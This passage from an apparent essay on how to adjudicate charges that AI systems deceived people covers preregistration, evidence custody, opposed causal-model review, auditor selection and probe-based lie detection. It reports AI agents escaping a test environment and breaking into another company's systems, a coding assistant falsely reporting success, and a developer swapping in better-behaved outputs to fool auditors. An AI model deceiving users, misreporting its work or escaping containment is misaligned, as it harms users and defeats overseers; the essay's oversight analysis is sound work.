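*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals and conferences encourage or require registration, and that authors who did not register explain why. Reviewers would ask how many configurations the authors had tried. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes whether the designers publicly recorded, before they finished building the evaluation, what it would measure and how they would select its tasks. For deception tests, this would help with the choice of scenarios, which can determine the verdict before any system is tested.

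*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how developers report evaluations of dangerous capabilities related to chemical and biological weapons, is the proposal closest to a rule for deception verdicts. At a minimum, a report must state what results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether the developer registered those interpretations beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. The stated aim is to prevent developers from changing their criteria after seeing the results. Developers could adopt the same rule for deception, without accepting any formal definition of it, by stating before a test how many misleading reports would count as a failure.

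### Incidents that have already happened

Before any incident occurs, both sides of a potential dispute about deception can agree on an incident protocol that sets who writes the charge, which standard variables apply, who holds the evidence and how soon each side must commit to a model. They can't register a model of the incident itself that early, and by the time a user complains that a chatbot misled them, both sides know the answer it gave and probably the harm that followed. No developer appears to have published an incident protocol for disputes about deception.

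Such a protocol would order its steps to limit hindsight. When a complaint arrives, a custodian secures the logs and the version of the system involved. Each side receives the complaint and the disputed exchange, but not the rest of the logs, and may not rerun the conversation. Both sides register their causal models and say which further evidence would support or defeat them. The custodian releases the logs and allows tests only after both sides have done this.

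The tests should be run on the system as it was at the time of the disputed behavior. Chou and colleagues recommend that firms keep dated versions of deployed models, so that a contested decision can be tested on the model that made it. Otherwise a firm could defend an old decision with a new model that happens to support it. They had in mind automated decisions such as loan refusals, which may be possible to rerun with just the model and the applicant's data. For a chatbot or coding assistant, the custodian would also need the operator's instructions, the sampling settings, the surrounding software and whatever the system's tools returned at the time.

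With all that preserved, investigators can replay the conversation hundreds of times with one thing changed, for example by telling the system that the user will accept the work whatever the report contains. If the false claim then disappears, they have evidence of purpose that they could not get from studying the original transcript. They can also find out whether the original answer was typical or rare.

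Investigators can't rerun the user's decision, so they have to rely on testimony about whether a true answer would have changed it, and people who have lost money have reasons to remember relying on what they read. Preserving old versions and conversations also takes up storage, gives thieves more copies to steal, and keeps private conversations in existence for longer. A protocol could set a fixed preservation period, extend it for any version under dispute, and let users consent to the storage of their conversations when they complain. If a complaint arrived after that period, investigators would have only the transcript and whatever causal model each side preferred.

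## Opposed review and the choice of auditor

Two parties can answer the same charge, use the standard variables, register their models on time and still reach opposite verdicts. Under Joseph Halpern's definition, one event causes another only relative to a model, and two closely related models can give different results. Halpern, whose work on causation underlies the formal tests of blame and intention, calls this "a feature of the definition" in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2018) because it moves the dispute to "the right arena", where people argue about which model better represents the part of the world they care about. He adds that lawyers have such arguments all the time.

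### What a formal model adds to a quarrel

One can object that a developer and an auditor who disagreed about whether S deceived T will now disagree instead about which model of S is right, and Halpern's definition does not rank models. They may even be worse off, since most people can follow an argument about deception but few can follow one about information links.

In a puzzle from American law, based on a 1928 Alabama case, a company rented out a car with defective brakes, the driver never tried to brake, and the car hit a pedestrian. Repairing the brakes alone would not have prevented the injury, because the driver did not use them, and neither would pressing the pedal, because the brakes did not work. Legal scholars still disagree about whether the company or the driver caused the injury.

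In the simplest model, the car stops only if the brakes work and the driver presses the pedal. The two failures play the same role in that equation, so a definition that depends only on the equations must apply equally to the company and the driver. Anyone who wants to blame the driver alone must change the model, for example by adding the option of steering round the pedestrian. Witnesses can say whether there was room to do that, but they can't settle who was "really" responsible.

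A good lawyer might have thought of steering without any equations. The advantage of the model is that both sides have to write down their assumptions where the other can find them. They can then check which assumptions affect the verdict and stop arguing about the rest.

### A procedure for opposed review

Opposed review could use this in four steps.

1. Each side files a complete causal model that answers the charge, with its evidence for each part.
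2. Each side names the fewest changes to the other's model that would reverse its verdict.
3. For every change on either list, the two sides agree on a test, and on which results would favour whom, before anyone runs it.
4. A neutral panel rules on any difference that no test can settle, or for which the sides cannot agree on a test.

Halpern and Hana Chockler also measure responsibility by counting changes. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote decides the result. Five voters would have to switch, making it 6–5, before each remaining vote for the winner became decisive. If *N* such changes are needed, each of the winner's voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), which is 1/6 here. In an election that ends 6–5, no changes are needed, so each winning vote has a responsibility of 1.

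Suppose the auditor in the war game files the original model, in which S observes its type and a weak S prefers to retreat. The developer replies with a model in which S does not observe its type and also values defending for its own sake. The table shows what happens to the charge of purposeful deception when the auditor changes the developer's model. Its payoffs are for a weak S when T is certain to hold off.

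| Change to the developer's model | Does S observe its type? | Payoff for defending | Payoff for retreating | Purposeful deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 3 | 2 | No |
| S observes its type | Yes | 3 | 2 | No |
| A weak S prefers to retreat | No | 2 | 3 | No |
| Both | Yes | 2 | 3 | Yes |

The auditor has to list two changes and win the argument for both, while the developer can reverse the auditor's verdict with either of two changes. By Halpern's measure, each of the developer's two assumptions has a responsibility of 1/2 for the finding of no deception, because the finding depends on either assumption only once the other has been changed. To establish the lesser charge of knowingly misleading, the auditor would need only the change to what S observes.

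The number of changes should not serve as a score for how robust a verdict is. A party could split one assumption into five variables and claim that its opponent had five points to win. The election example has the same problem, because one change would reverse the result in a model with a single variable for the margin of victory. The lists are useful because the panel can use them to decide what to investigate.

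The auditor's registration record already contains a test for each difference in this example: the neutral question about S's type and the games in which T must hold off no matter what S does.

A party that expects to lose may reject every test its opponent proposes. The panel should then choose the test itself. If the party still withholds what the test requires, the panel should assume the result least favourable to that party. Some disagreements can't be settled by a test. For example, whether S or its operator counts as the signaller may depend on what the finding is for. The panel has to decide such questions by argument, using criteria the parties knew beforehand for what makes a model sound.

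The panel should avoid a compromise between the two models, because a party that expected one would search for the most extreme model it could defend. The motivated party in the experiments by Chou and colleagues gained in a similar way by choosing its partner for Reconcile.

### The Harvard admissions trial

A lawsuit over admissions to Harvard tested something close to this procedure. Students for Fair Admissions, a group that opposes racial preferences, sued the university in 2014. In its post-trial brief, the group alleged that Harvard penalized Asian American applicants in two of its ratings and in its final decisions.

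The Harvard Crimson's *The Harvard Admissions Lawsuit Decision, Analyzed* (2019) recounts how each side hired an economics professor and the two reached opposite conclusions. Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University, hired by the plaintiffs, found discrimination, while David Card of the University of California, Berkeley, hired by Harvard, found none. Both were credible economists, and Card won a Nobel prize two years after the verdict.

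The experts used the same records, covering six years of applicants, and the same method, logistic regression. It estimates how the chance of admission varies with one characteristic, such as race, with the model's other characteristics held fixed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) identified five important differences between the experts' models and ruled on each.

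| Modelling choice | Arcidiacono | Card | The judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the effect of race differ for disadvantaged applicants | Yes | No | Yes |
| Personal rating | Left out | Included | Consider both versions |
| Recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and applicants on the dean's list | Left out | Included | Included |
| Six years of applicants | Pooled | Separate model for each year | Separate models |
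| Parents' occupation, intended career, staff interview | Left out | Included | Included |

The judge, Allison Burroughs, called both approaches defensible but gave reasons for preferring one or the other. Athletes, alumni children and the rest of that group made up about 30% of the students Harvard admitted, and Arcidiacono accepted that Harvard did not discriminate against the Asian Americans among them. Burroughs thought that leaving out the applicants least likely to have suffered discrimination distorted the analysis, just as leaving out the most likely would.

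Arcidiacono had dropped parents' occupations partly because Harvard's categories changed from year to year. Many parents whom Harvard recorded in low-skilled jobs one year would probably have counted as self-employed the next. Burroughs agreed this was a problem for a model that pooled the years, but Card modelled each year separately, so the changes did not matter. Burroughs preferred to keep the variable because it was correlated with race.

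It was harder to decide whether to include the personal rating, which admissions officers gave each applicant for qualities such as character, leadership, self-confidence and grit. Arcidiacono estimated that an average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a strong score (2 or better), compared with 21.6% if race had played no part. He argued that the rating was itself biased. If so, including it in a model of admissions would hide some of the discrimination, because the model would attribute an effect of race to a low personal rating.

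Card included the rating because it contained information from essays and recommendations that no other variable captured. If Asian American applicants had weaker recommendations for reasons outside Harvard's control, leaving the rating out of the model would make the effect on admissions look like bias by Harvard's officers. On appeal, the *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics* (2020) defended his choice as methodologically sound.

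In terms of a causal model, the two experts disagreed about one arrow, from an applicant's race to the score that an officer gave. They agreed about Harvard's "overall" rating, which both left out because Harvard acknowledged that race directly affected it.

Burroughs accepted that the gap in personal ratings was statistically significant, partly because Harvard had offered no rival model of the ratings. She thought recommendations explained some of the gap. Among applicants with an academic score of 2, about 43% of white students had very strong recommendations, compared with about 37% of Asian Americans. She could not say how much of the remaining gap came from unconscious bias, and admitted that the disparity had "not been fully and satisfactorily explained".

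She then combined the models, starting from Card's and letting the effect of race differ for disadvantaged applicants, as Arcidiacono had. In this model, being Asian American slightly lowered an applicant's chances, but the effect was statistically significant, and so supported the plaintiffs, only when she left out the personal rating.

The size of the effect changed less than its significance. With or without the personal rating, the average reduction in an applicant's chances was well below one percentage point. Burroughs considered this slight, and she ruled for Harvard partly for that reason and partly because admissions officers testified that they had seen no discrimination. She arguably gave the effect too little weight. Harvard admitted only around 6% of applicants in those years, so losing half a percentage point would have reduced the average applicant's chance by about a twelfth.

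Her method still has much to recommend it. She ruled on each difference between the professors separately, instead of averaging their results or choosing the more impressive one. This showed readers which choice mattered most, and anyone who disagrees with her about the personal rating can see what would follow.

Under opposed review, someone would also have tried to test that choice. For example, officers could have rescored a sample of old files after a clerk removed names and other signs of race. If the gap had disappeared, Arcidiacono would have had a strong argument for leaving the rating out. If it had remained, the officers' knowledge of an applicant's race would have looked less important. The result might not have been conclusive, since essays often reveal race and a teacher's bias would remain in a recommendation.

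Harvard won again on appeal but lost six to two in the Supreme Court in June 2023. The Court held that Harvard's use of race in admissions was unlawful, without deciding which expert had the better model. Chief Justice John Roberts did cite the appeal court's finding that considering race had reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%.

That figure compares Harvard's policy with one that ignores race, whereas the experts had mainly argued about whether Asian Americans fared worse than similar white applicants. A policy can reduce Asian American admissions without treating Asian Americans worse than similar white applicants, and Burroughs had found that Harvard's policy led it to admit fewer Asian American and white students. The change in comparison resembles a change of reference policy in the war game. A developer could win every argument about its model and still lose because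 a later tribunal compared the system with something else, unless the charge had specified the comparison.

### Variables that a model leaves out

Every model leaves something out, so a critic can always name a missing variable. The Supreme Court considered how much weight this criticism deserves in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service claimed that it paid them less because of their race. Their regression included race, education, length of service and job title. An appeal court refused to accept the regression as evidence of discrimination because it omitted other influences on pay, such as differences between counties.

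The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. Omitting a variable normally weakens a regression as evidence but does not make it inadmissible, although some regressions may be too incomplete to be worth considering. The Court also criticized the employer for listing factors that affected pay without trying to show that including them made the racial gap disappear.

Opposed review could adopt the same rule. A party that complains of a missing variable should add it to the model and show that the verdict changes. A developer could not then answer a charge just by saying that a language model's output has many causes. The rule also explains why having no model of the personal rating hurt Harvard's case. Harvard had nothing to set against Arcidiacono's estimate, so the judge accepted the part of it that the data supported.

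The exception for very incomplete models matters more for deception than for pay. Halpern's example is a man with lung cancer. If the model has no variable for smoking, nobody can use it to conclude that smoking caused the cancer. A model of the war game that omits S's type has the same fault. A panel should send such a model back instead of giving it less weight.

The rule is unfair to a critic who cannot get the data. An auditor may suspect that an operator's hidden instruction explains a system's false reports but have no copy of the instruction. The auditor should then only have to name the missing variable and explain why it might matter, and the side that holds the information should have to produce it.

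### Experts who answer to the tribunal

Courts have tried to reduce partisanship by appointing their own experts. Rule 706 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge do this and lets both sides question the expert. In most civil cases, the parties share the cost as the judge directs. Judges seldom use the power. When Cecil and Willging surveyed federal judges for *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), only about a fifth had ever appointed an expert.

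Some of that reluctance is sensible. A single expert also has a preferred model, and a judge who trusts that expert may never learn of another. If Burroughs had heard only from a neutral economist who shared Card's approach, she might have taken the personal rating for a routine control variable.

Another approach keeps both sides' experts but has them discuss the case with each other directly. English civil courts can order experts to meet before trial and produce a joint statement of where they agree, where they disagree and why. Australian courts often go further and hear opposing experts together, a practice called concurrent evidence or, informally, "hot-tubbing". The experts sit side by side, answer the same questions and may question each other.

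A joint statement is similar to the lists of changes in opposed review, though it usually records the reasons for a disagreement without committing anyone to a test. Hearing experts together also makes it harder to hide a weak assumption from a judge who would not have spotted it on their own. But a confident speaker can dominate the session, and experts trained in the same tradition may agree on an assumption that should have been challenged. Exchanging written lists before the experts meet would help with the first problem. The panel could include someone from outside the field to address the second.

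### Who pays the expert

Experts may lean towards the side that hired them even if they try to be fair. Lawyers choose experts who are likely to help, so comparing real prosecution and defence experts cannot show how much of the difference in their opinions comes from being hired. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) used an experiment to separate the effect of being hired from the effect of lawyers' selection.

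Researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score each offender on two standard measures of risk. Some of the experts believed they were working for the prosecution, and others for the defence. The researchers assigned the sides, so no lawyer could have picked experts who already favoured their side.

Experts who thought they were helping the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than experts who thought they were helping the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which puts the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts if scores follow a bell curve. The differences were larger on a psychopathy checklist, which requires the expert to interpret a person's character, than on a measure based mostly on facts such as age and earlier convictions.

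These experts had much less reason for loyalty than a real auditor, who may have worked for the same client for years. But they also didn't face cross-examination, and the prospect of it might have made them more careful. The contrast between the two measures supports using standard variables, because tighter scoring rules left the experts less room to favour their side. Choosing a causal model of a chatbot leaves more room for interpretation than scoring either measure.

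Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%.

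The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements as a check, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

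The plants received all these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. That matters for deception verdicts because no instrument can measure deception the way a meter measures a chimney's emissions. The nearest equivalent to a repeat measurement would be for a second auditor to rerun the registered tests on the same version of the system and apply the same decision rule. This would catch an auditor who misreported how often S retreated, but not one who chose a convenient proposition, so the opposing side still has to review the causal model.

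Random assignment also works best with many competent auditors. If only five firms can test a frontier model, the developer will be audited by each of them repeatedly and can offer them other work. A central fund would have to bar auditors from taking that work and pay them enough to do without it.

In opposed review, the people who argue for the developer's or the accuser's causal model need not be neutral. Each side can pay them openly, because each has an opponent looking for mistakes. The people who run the agreed tests and sit on the panel have no such opponent, so they should be assigned at random and paid from a fund. Developers might contribute to the fund in proportion to their revenue, without choosing whom it supports.

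### What an opposing reviewer needs to see

Even a well-chosen reviewer can do little without access to the system. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could investigate only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information in their report.

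An investigation on those terms could examine what the agents had written and done, but it could not establish what they would have done in other circumstances, because that requires running the model. An opposing expert could not have checked any part of the argument that rested on redacted material. The incident also fell outside California's mandatory reporting rules, which cover only a narrow class of harms.

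Developers resist wider access because it could expose trade secrets and users' private information. Goyal and colleagues therefore asked how much access an auditor needs, and whether more data or computing power could make up for having less access. In three simulated audits, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many examples it had, and how large it was.

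They scored two of the audits by how often the probe gave a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. On this scale, random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

One audit tested whether a probe could detect a cheating developer. The simulated developer received a query and sometimes returned the model's answer to a different query. When the probe was given only the model's yes-or-no predictions, it scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. Access to the model's raw numerical output raised the probe's score by 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

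These were tiny models with five inputs each, so the figures would not carry over to a chatbot. But the result suggests that a reviewer who sees only a system's answers may not be able to tell whether the developer has substituted a better-behaved one. A custodian who holds a dated copy of the system and runs the tests on it would prevent the substitution.

Another audit tested whether a probe could tell if a reply was a lie, using four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 example conversations but no access to the model's internal layers, the probe scored 0.90 on average. With one internal layer, it scored 0.92 from only 100 examples and 0.98 from 3,000. Deeper layers added 0.01 or less each, and a probe 25 times as large improved the score by at most 0.035. Full access raised the score by 0.21 for Mistral but by only 0.08 for Gemma, because the probe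 could already do well on Gemma's replies from the text alone.

A court should be wary of relying on such a probe. The lies in its training examples were wrong answers that a model gave when instructed to deceive, on questions it otherwise answered correctly. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on other kinds of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On lies in which a model changed its answer under pressure to avoid harm, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the lies in their training examples.

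The third audit estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. In that audit, more queries and a larger probe helped more than access to the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose.

For a deception charge, the most useful access is to the preserved system and conversation, with enough computing time to repeat each test a few hundred times. Access to internal layers may help with a dispute about what S believed, but a probe's score should count only if the probe has been accurate on similar cases whose answers both sides accept.

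Both sides should get the same access for the agreed tests. If the developer can run the system freely but the auditor is limited to a hundred queries, the developer can try tests privately before deciding which to accept. A custodian can provide equal access while protecting trade secrets by running both sides' tests on the developer's machines and releasing only the results that the registration record calls for.

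### Who chooses auditors at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, American rules on AI audits mostly let the company under audit choose its auditor. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes furthest. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), from 2028 a large developer of frontier models must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls. The developer therefore selects the auditor and would ordinarily pay for the audit.

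The act does limit whom the developer can select. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and that the law includes rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the report. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, summarizes these rules as a ban on any financial interest in the developer and a duty to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The auditor also gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

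These are substantial protections, and the access is far better than METR had at OpenAI. But the ban on financial interests presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, since otherwise nobody could do the work. A firm that owns no shares in a developer can still want next year's contract, as Gujarat's auditors did. The Illinois audit also concerns whether a developer has followed the act and its own safety framework, so it would not normally determine whether a particular system deceived somebody.

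California has regulated auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the official digest of a law enacted in September. The state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. An auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if an interest or relationship would be likely to impair the auditor's independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

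The digest does not specify who chooses the auditor or who pays, so both probably depend on the law that requires the audit. A 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill as covering audits required by state statute, but California's frontier AI law, unlike Illinois's, requires none. The 2025 version of the bill, as summarized by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, barred auditors from having any financial interest in the company except one "necessary for the performance of the audit", which allowed for their fee, and from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The digest of the enacted law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit.

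Federal arrangements are weaker still. In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (2026) described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so in practice each company can choose its own auditor and negotiate the fee. A bill before the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits.

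Some laboratories have also promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with much better access than an ordinary auditor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made that commitment in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic therefore chose its own evaluator and, unless someone else is funding the work, is also paying it.

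Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and a larger number of outside auditors who are more independent but see less. A dispute about deception could use both. The embedded evaluators could preserve the system and run the agreed tests, while the outside auditors could file the opposing model and sit on the panel. This would work only if the embedded evaluators answered to the custodian during the dispute and the developer could not dismiss them over the result.

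None of these arrangements appears to prevent a developer from giving up its choice of auditor. It could pay a fixed fee to a custodian, who would draw a qualified auditor by lot. Once California's registry exists, the custodian could draw from that public list. A developer confident in its system would lose little by doing this, and its critics would find a favourable verdict harder to dismiss.

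## Testing the model and ruling when models disagree

After opposed review, the panel may still have several causal models to consider. It must decide which are admissible, meaning that they fit the charge and the evidence and break no agreed rule of construction, and then rule using those models. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest checks that a reviewer can run on any causal model. They wanted a lawyer to be able to justify a model in court, and the opposing lawyer to know which attacks on it are legitimate.

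### Checks on a single model

A model has to predict correctly what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a careless camper will go camping at the start of June unless there is a forest fire in May. If he goes, he will leave a campfire unattended and start a fire in June. Suppose one variable records the state of the forest, with values for no fire, a fire in May and a fire in June. The equations then imply that starting a fire in June would cause him to go camping at the start of the month, before the fire. Using a separate variable for each month solves the problem. A model of a chatbot conversation can go wrong in the same way if one variable covers the user's trust both before and after the disputed answer.

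A variable also needs enough values, as the example of the sergeant and the major showed, and the right number depends on what else is in the model. Suppose a man's front door is stuck and opens only with a hard shove. A variable with two values, for a hard shove or none, is enough to explain whether the door opens. If the house also has an alarm that any push will set off, the variable needs a third value for an ordinary push. Similarly, "true" and "false" might be enough to describe a coding assistant's report if its only reader is an expert who accepts nothing vague. If a novice would accept the code after a vague report, the variable also needs a value for "vague".

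Different variables must not be logically linked. If one variable records whether Martha says hello and another whether she says hello loudly, an intervention in which she says hello loudly without saying hello makes no sense. In the war game, adding a variable for "S bluffs" to a model that already has S's type and action would be the same mistake, because bluffing just means defending while weak.

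### Who broke the bottle?

The last check is whether the verdict stops changing as the modeller adds variables. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she had not thrown. Most people would say that Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the bottle to break.

If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so removing her throw alone doesn't show that it was a cause. The definition of causation that Halpern and Hitchcock use therefore lets the modeller change other facts as well. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have broken only if Suzy threw, so her throw counts as a cause.

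The simplest model has one variable each for Suzy's throw, Billy's throw and the bottle, and the bottle breaks if either child throws. The two throws play the same role in this model, so Billy's throw counts as a cause for the same reason Suzy's does.

Now add a variable for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and another for whether Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact. The equations become:

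- Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle breaks if either rock hits.

The definition further requires that, with Suzy's throw removed, the bottle must break when Billy throws for his throw to count as a cause, even if the modeller holds intermediate steps at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit an intact bottle. If the modeller holds that fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break when Billy throws, so his throw was not a cause. Suzy's throw passes the corresponding test because her rock did hit the bottle. Adding two variables has changed the answer from both children to Suzy alone.

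Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a model can show which of two possible causes was the real one only if it includes something that would differ between the two cases. In a shooting, this might be the side on which the bullet entered. Suppose a coding assistant falsely reported success on faulty code, a colleague approved the code, and a user then accepted it. A model with only these three events can't show whether the report or the approval caused the acceptance. It might also need a variable for whether the user opened the report before accepting the code.

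A modeller can always add another variable, so the panel needs to know when to stop. Halpern and Hitchcock regard a model as sufficient if adding more variables would not change its verdict. They suspect that a new variable matters only if it creates a new causal path, like the one from Suzy's throw, through her rock hitting the bottle, to Billy's rock not hitting it.

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that the verdict may never settle as the modeller adds variables. He constructs an endless sequence of models in which each adds a variable to the previous one and keeps all its existing relationships, yet the verdict alternates between "yes" and "no". But each return to "yes" depends on a new variable taking an abnormal value. If the modeller may not appeal to such values, adding variables can change a "yes" to a "no" but not back.

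In a deception case, this asymmetry favours the developer. Adding a variable may overturn a finding that S's action caused T's decision, but further additions of this kind cannot overturn a finding that it did not. The panel should therefore require evidence that an added variable describes something that really happened, as Suzy's hit did. The theorem does not cover findings about intention, because adding a motive to the model can reverse them in either direction.

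### What the checks leave open

Halpern and Hitchcock do not expect these checks to single out one model. In the war game, a model in which a weak S prefers to retreat and a model in which it prefers to defend both pass all of them.

Even accuracy is open to dispute. McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, argues that a model is accurate only relative to a set of background possibilities. Her example is Alice, a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. If a chip in the yard were red, Alice would peck at it, because the only red chips there are scarlet. But if chips could be any colour, a red one might be crimson, and she would ignore it. A model with a variable for "red or not red" is therefore accurate only if we hold the factory's range of colours fixed.

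The same issue arises in the version of the war game where an operator can give only two orders. That version is accurate if we hold the operator's software fixed, but not if we allow that the operator could have installed software with an honest setting. McDonald proposes including the background possibilities in the causal claim. A panel could do this by stating in its ruling what it held fixed and why.

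### Running every defensible model

Researchers have a similar problem when they can analyse the same data in several reasonable ways. One response is a *multiverse analysis*, in which they run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. A *specification curve* displays these results in order of size and shows which choices produced each.

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) shows how much a single analysis can conceal. The researchers gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had encountered in their careers.

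The teams estimated how the odds of a red card differed between players with the darkest skin and those with the lightest. Estimates for the darkest-skinned players ranged from 11% lower odds to nearly three times the odds, with a median of 31% higher. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences. Their ratings of the quality of one another's work did not explain them either. A panel that asks experts which model looks best may therefore fail to find the right one.

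Some of the disagreement may have come from ambiguity in the question. It could mean whether darker-skinned players get more red cards overall, or whether they get more than lighter-skinned players who play in the same position and foul as often. Two teams could each answer a different version correctly and reach different conclusions. In a deception case, a precise charge would reduce this kind of disagreement.

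The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* reports that the study recommends a multiverse analysis or specification curve for researchers who can't afford to recruit 29 teams.

### Twelve models of the war game

The war game is small enough for a complete multiverse analysis. Take four of the modelling choices discussed earlier and allow two options for each:

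- The proposition is "S is strong" or "S is defending".
- S observes its type or does not.
- The reference policy is the honest one or "always retreat".
- A weak S prefers retreating, as in the original game, or has the flat taste for defending.

These choices give 16 combinations, but four are incoherent because S can't follow the honest policy without observing its type. The table covers the other 12, with a verdict on each of the two propositions in every row. The figures are S's average payoffs over all battles.

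| Does S observe its type? | Reference policy | A weak S prefers | Always defend | Reference policy, with no attack | Verdict on "S is strong" | Verdict on "S is defending" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Honest | Retreating | 2.9 | 3.0 | Deception | No deception |
| Yes | Honest | Defending | 3.0 | 2.9 | No deception | No deception |
| Yes | Always retreat | Retreating | 2.9 | 2.1 | No deception | No deception |
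| Yes | Always retreat | Defending | 3.0 | 2.0 | No deception | No deception |
| No | Always retreat | Retreating | 2.9 | 2.1 | No deception | No deception |
| No | Always retreat | Defending | 3.0 | 2.0 | No deception | No deception |

Only one of the 12 models, the original used by Sahbane and colleagues, leads to a finding of deception. A developer might count the other 11 as a majority for acquittal.

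Counting models in this way would be wrong because the 12 models are not independent, and there is no reason to treat them as equally likely to be right. Six of them use the proposition "S is defending", which T believes correctly whatever the other choices are. Those six all count towards acquittal but are irrelevant to whether S deceived T about its strength.

Counting also rewards whoever adds more models, even if they have learned nothing new about S. The developer could include another true proposition, such as "S is on the battlefield", and reduce the share of models in which S counts as deceptive from 1 in 12 to 1 in 18. The auditor could instead replace the weak S's one-point preference for retreating with ten versions, from 0.1 points to 1 point. S would then count as deceptive in 10 of 66 models, or 15%, nearly double the original share.

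The count also changes if the panel judges the weak battles separately, as the charge requires. Two models then lead to a finding of deception: the original and its counterpart with "always retreat" as the reference. If the panel used the payoffs of a weak S even where S could not know it was weak, the count would rise to three.

### Eliminating models

A multiverse analysis is more useful for finding out which choices matter. The panel can then look for evidence about each of those choices and use it to eliminate models.

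The charge specifies "S is strong" as the proposition, which eliminates six of the 12 models. If the logs show that S received its type before acting, and S also passes the test with the neutral question, we can eliminate the two models in which S doesn't observe its type. The agreed standard of honesty makes the honest policy the reference, which eliminates two more. Using that reference also ends the argument about averages, which arose only when the reference was "always retreat".

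If the logs had shown that S never received its type, the panel could have cleared S of purposeful deception without further testing. The two remaining models disagreed about what S prefers, but neither would have implied purposeful deception.

With S informed, the panel has two models left, and they differ only in whether a weak S prefers to retreat or to defend. The panel can't tell them apart using the ordinary game, but it can using a game in which T is certain not to attack. The table gives the payoffs of a weak S.

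| A weak S prefers | Ordinary game: defend | Ordinary game: retreat | No attack: defend | No attack: retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreating | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Defending | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Both models predict that a weak S will defend in the ordinary game. When T cannot attack, one model predicts that a weak S will retreat and the other that it will still defend. The auditor's registration record already includes this experiment as situation C.

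Ward and colleagues describe a real experiment of this kind with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so an agent that ran to the right might have been aiming for the coin or just for the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored it and kept running. By the intention test, the agent had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change course for them.

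### What can go wrong with the experiment

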